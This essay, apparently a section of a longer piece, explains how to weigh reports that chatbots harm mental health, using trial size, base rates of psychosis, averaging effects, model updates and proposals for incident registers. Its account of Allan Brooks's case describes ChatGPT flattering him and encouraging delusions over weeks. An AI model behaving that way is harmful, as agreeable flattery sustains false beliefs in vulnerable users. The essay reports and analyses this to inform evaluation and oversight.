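A trial of 981 people could easily miss a harm that affects 0.07% of users, OpenAI's figure. The chance that it would include no cases is about 50%. That calculation assumes that the participants resembled other users, but they differed in how long they used the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. If the danger comes from talking to a chatbot for hours every day, a much larger trial of short conversations could miss it too.

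### Illness that would have happened anyway

The opposite mistake is to assume that a chatbot caused an illness because the illness began after someone started using it. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and estimated that 26.6 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. The studies date from before ChatGPT, so it cannot have affected the result. Applying that rate to ChatGPT's users gives:

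900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 240,000 people a year

About 20,000 users a month would therefore have a first episode of psychosis even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mind. Many would have used it shortly beforehand, and some would have talked to it about their delusions.

The 240,000 is a rough figure. Healio (2017) describes a study in which the yearly rate ranged from 6 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 46 in Paris. Those rates would give 54,000 to 415,000 cases a year among 900 million users. The rate also varied with age and was highest among men aged 18 to 24, so the true figure depends on who uses ChatGPT.

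The calculation shows that timing by itself is weak evidence, not that the reported cases are coincidences. If chatbots increased the risk by a tenth, they would cause about 24,000 extra cases a year, and that increase would be hard to detect when the ordinary rate is so uncertain. A listener needs evidence that would be less likely if the timing were a coincidence, such as a transcript in which the chatbot introduces a delusion that the user had not mentioned.

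A randomised trial could in principle settle the question, but it would need about 87,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the ordinary rate. Researchers would also have to keep one group away from chatbots.

### How an average of zero can hide harm

Even a very large trial could find no average effect when a tool had hurt many people. The average combines gains and losses:

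average effect = (share helped × average gain) − (share harmed × average loss)

Suppose a chatbot makes 80% of people 0.1 points less lonely and 10% of people 0.8 points lonelier, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is (0.8 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.8), which is zero. Someone in the harmed 10% who says the chatbot made them lonelier is right, and so is a researcher who reports no average effect.

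The trial could not identify the harmed 10%, because it would observe each person either with the chatbot or without it, not both. Scores might be more spread out in the chatbot group, which would suggest that the chatbot affected people differently. Researchers can also name the groups they are worried about before the trial and compare results within each group. If they look through dozens of traits afterwards, some will seem important by chance. Fang and colleagues found that participants who had used companion chatbots before tended to become more dependent on ChatGPT, but they presented this as an idea for further research.

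Gains and losses can also cancel out within one person. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to personal topics ended up lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A single wellbeing score combining the two might have shown no difference.

For some harms, the effect on an individual can be measured. If Wilson tossed his coin every month for two years, he would have about 12 months with Claude and 12 without. The comparison would average only his own months, so other people's gains could not hide his losses.

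### How evidence goes out of date

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the version of 15 August. OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. But even if the real improvement was much smaller, a conversation from August would be a poor guide to how ChatGPT would have answered in November.

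Figures for whole populations go out of date just as individual reports do. The trial's 981 participants used GPT-4o, which is no longer in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's weekly estimates date from October 2025. If a company rejects an old complaint because the model has changed, it should not use an equally old trial to show that the current model is safe.

How quickly a report becomes outdated depends on what caused the problem. If ChatGPT encouraged a delusion because it was too agreeable, one update might fix that and a later one might bring it back. Wilson's complaint is likely to stay relevant longer, because better models do not remove the temptation he describes.

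### A procedure for combining the evidence

The four claims in a report of harm need different evidence, so a listener should weigh them separately.

| Claim | Best evidence | What figures for many users can add |
|---|---|---|
| What the person experienced | Their own account, and people who saw them at the time | Almost nothing |
| How they used the tool | Logs or transcripts | Whether their use was unusual |
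| That the tool caused the result | A comparison with and without the tool, or a trial of similar use | How often the same thing happens anyway |
| That it affects other people | Trials, surveys and records that could have detected it | How common it is, if the sample was suitable |

The listener should first write down what the person claims, with the date and the model if possible, then find the best available evidence for each claim and check whether the sources are independent. The listener should look for figures that would have been different if the claim were false, and ignore the rest. The four claims should be judged separately, because strong evidence for one can make the whole report seem better supported than it is.

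### Allan Brooks's report, claim by claim

Brooks, the Canadian who came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, is an unusually well-documented example. Adler writes that ChatGPT also led Brooks to believe he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and was receiving signals from his future self.

Brooks says that he held these beliefs and suffered severe psychological effects. He is the best witness to both, and his messages from the time support him. His report is no less reliable because most ChatGPT users have never held such beliefs. Determining whether he was psychotic would need a clinician's assessment.

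The transcripts are longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Just reading a million words at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours, or well over two hours a day for four weeks. That is about five times the daily use of the heaviest participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about use like his, and a listener should not cite its small average differences against him.

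The transcripts leave little doubt that ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's beliefs. It is harder to know whether he would have developed similar ones without it. Among users, 20,000 first episodes of psychosis are expected every month, which is a reason for caution about blaming ChatGPT. But Brooks gave up his beliefs with the help of another chatbot, and psychotic delusions usually resist that sort of correction, so ordinary psychosis may be the wrong comparison. A better one would be how often healthy people come to believe for several weeks that they must save the world, but none of the studies above gives that figure.

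Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery give some support to a causal role for ChatGPT, though they concerned everyday disputes and the effects were far smaller than a delusion. The combined evidence makes it likely that ChatGPT helped to sustain his beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was enough to start them.

Brooks wanted OpenAI to know what had happened so that it could protect other users. The Danish records and the accounts sent to the Human Line Project make it very unlikely that he was the only person whose delusions involved a chatbot. But neither these sources nor OpenAI's weekly estimates, which include people who were already ill, show how often chatbots cause delusions in healthy people.

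His report is also about GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. To learn whether a current model would behave the same way, researchers could give it the early part of his conversation and see how it continued. They would need to do this many times because the model's replies would vary and a real person would react differently to each one.

### The case for central incident reporting

Brooks had to find a journalist and a former OpenAI employee before anyone outside the company examined his conversation. Reiter points out that Britain and many other countries legally require people to report harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices to the government, but found no similar requirement for chatbots. Some projects, including the Human Line Project and the AI Incident Database, collect voluntary reports, but most people have never heard of them. Reiter proposes that governments require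 AI companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to report them too.

In October, Psychiatric Times (2025) published a complaint that technology companies did not carefully monitor or openly report the harm their chatbots did. OpenAI released its weekly estimates later that month, which partly answered the criticism. But the company chose what to measure and when to publish, and it has no obligation to publish estimates again.

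A central register would be most useful for harms that develop slowly. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of the April 2025 update, which OpenAI then withdrew. A delusion that took six weeks to develop would have become apparent after that version was gone. If each report recorded the model and the dates of use, investigators could still see that many cases began in the same week and ask the company what it had changed.

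The first drawback is the number of reports. If OpenAI had to report everyone it flagged for possible psychosis or mania, at its October rate it would report about 630,000 of its 900 million users each week. Many would be false alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with disturbing messages. Handing the work to AI is risky because it can present a possible link as a confirmed cause, as the OECD's entry on the Danish study shows.

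Reporting would also threaten users' privacy. A useful report may include a conversation about suicide, illness or a marriage, and removing the person's name may not hide who they are. Privacy rules prevented the Danish researchers from describing any of the 38 cases in detail. If people thought a chatbot might send their conversations to the government, some would stop telling it they were in danger.

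A badly designed register could reward companies that make little effort to detect incidents. Suppose one company's chatbot is involved in 1,000 serious incidents and the company detects 80% of them, while a rival's is involved in 2,000 and the rival detects 20%. The first company reports 800 and the second reports 400, so the more dangerous product appears twice as safe. Regulators would need to check how well each company detects incidents, for example by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of conversations under strict confidentiality.

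A narrower rule would avoid some of these drawbacks. Companies could report only the deaths, hospital admissions and similarly serious events they learn about, along with the number of people using each model. Doctors could report cases separately, so that the register did not depend on what companies chose to detect. Shah and Morrin recommend that clinicians consider asking patients which chatbots they use, how often, for what, and with what effect on their work and relationships. If clinicians asked every patient, they would also learn about those whom chatbots had helped or not affected.

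Those answers would make it possible to study rare harms without a trial of 174,000 people. Researchers could compare 300 patients just after a first episode of psychosis with 300 similar people who had not had one. If 30% of the patients and 20% of the others had been heavy chatbot users, the odds of heavy use would be about 1.7 times as high among the patients. That would be a reason to suspect chatbots, but early psychosis can also lead people to use them more. So the researchers would need logs from before the first symptoms, and patients could agree to share these.
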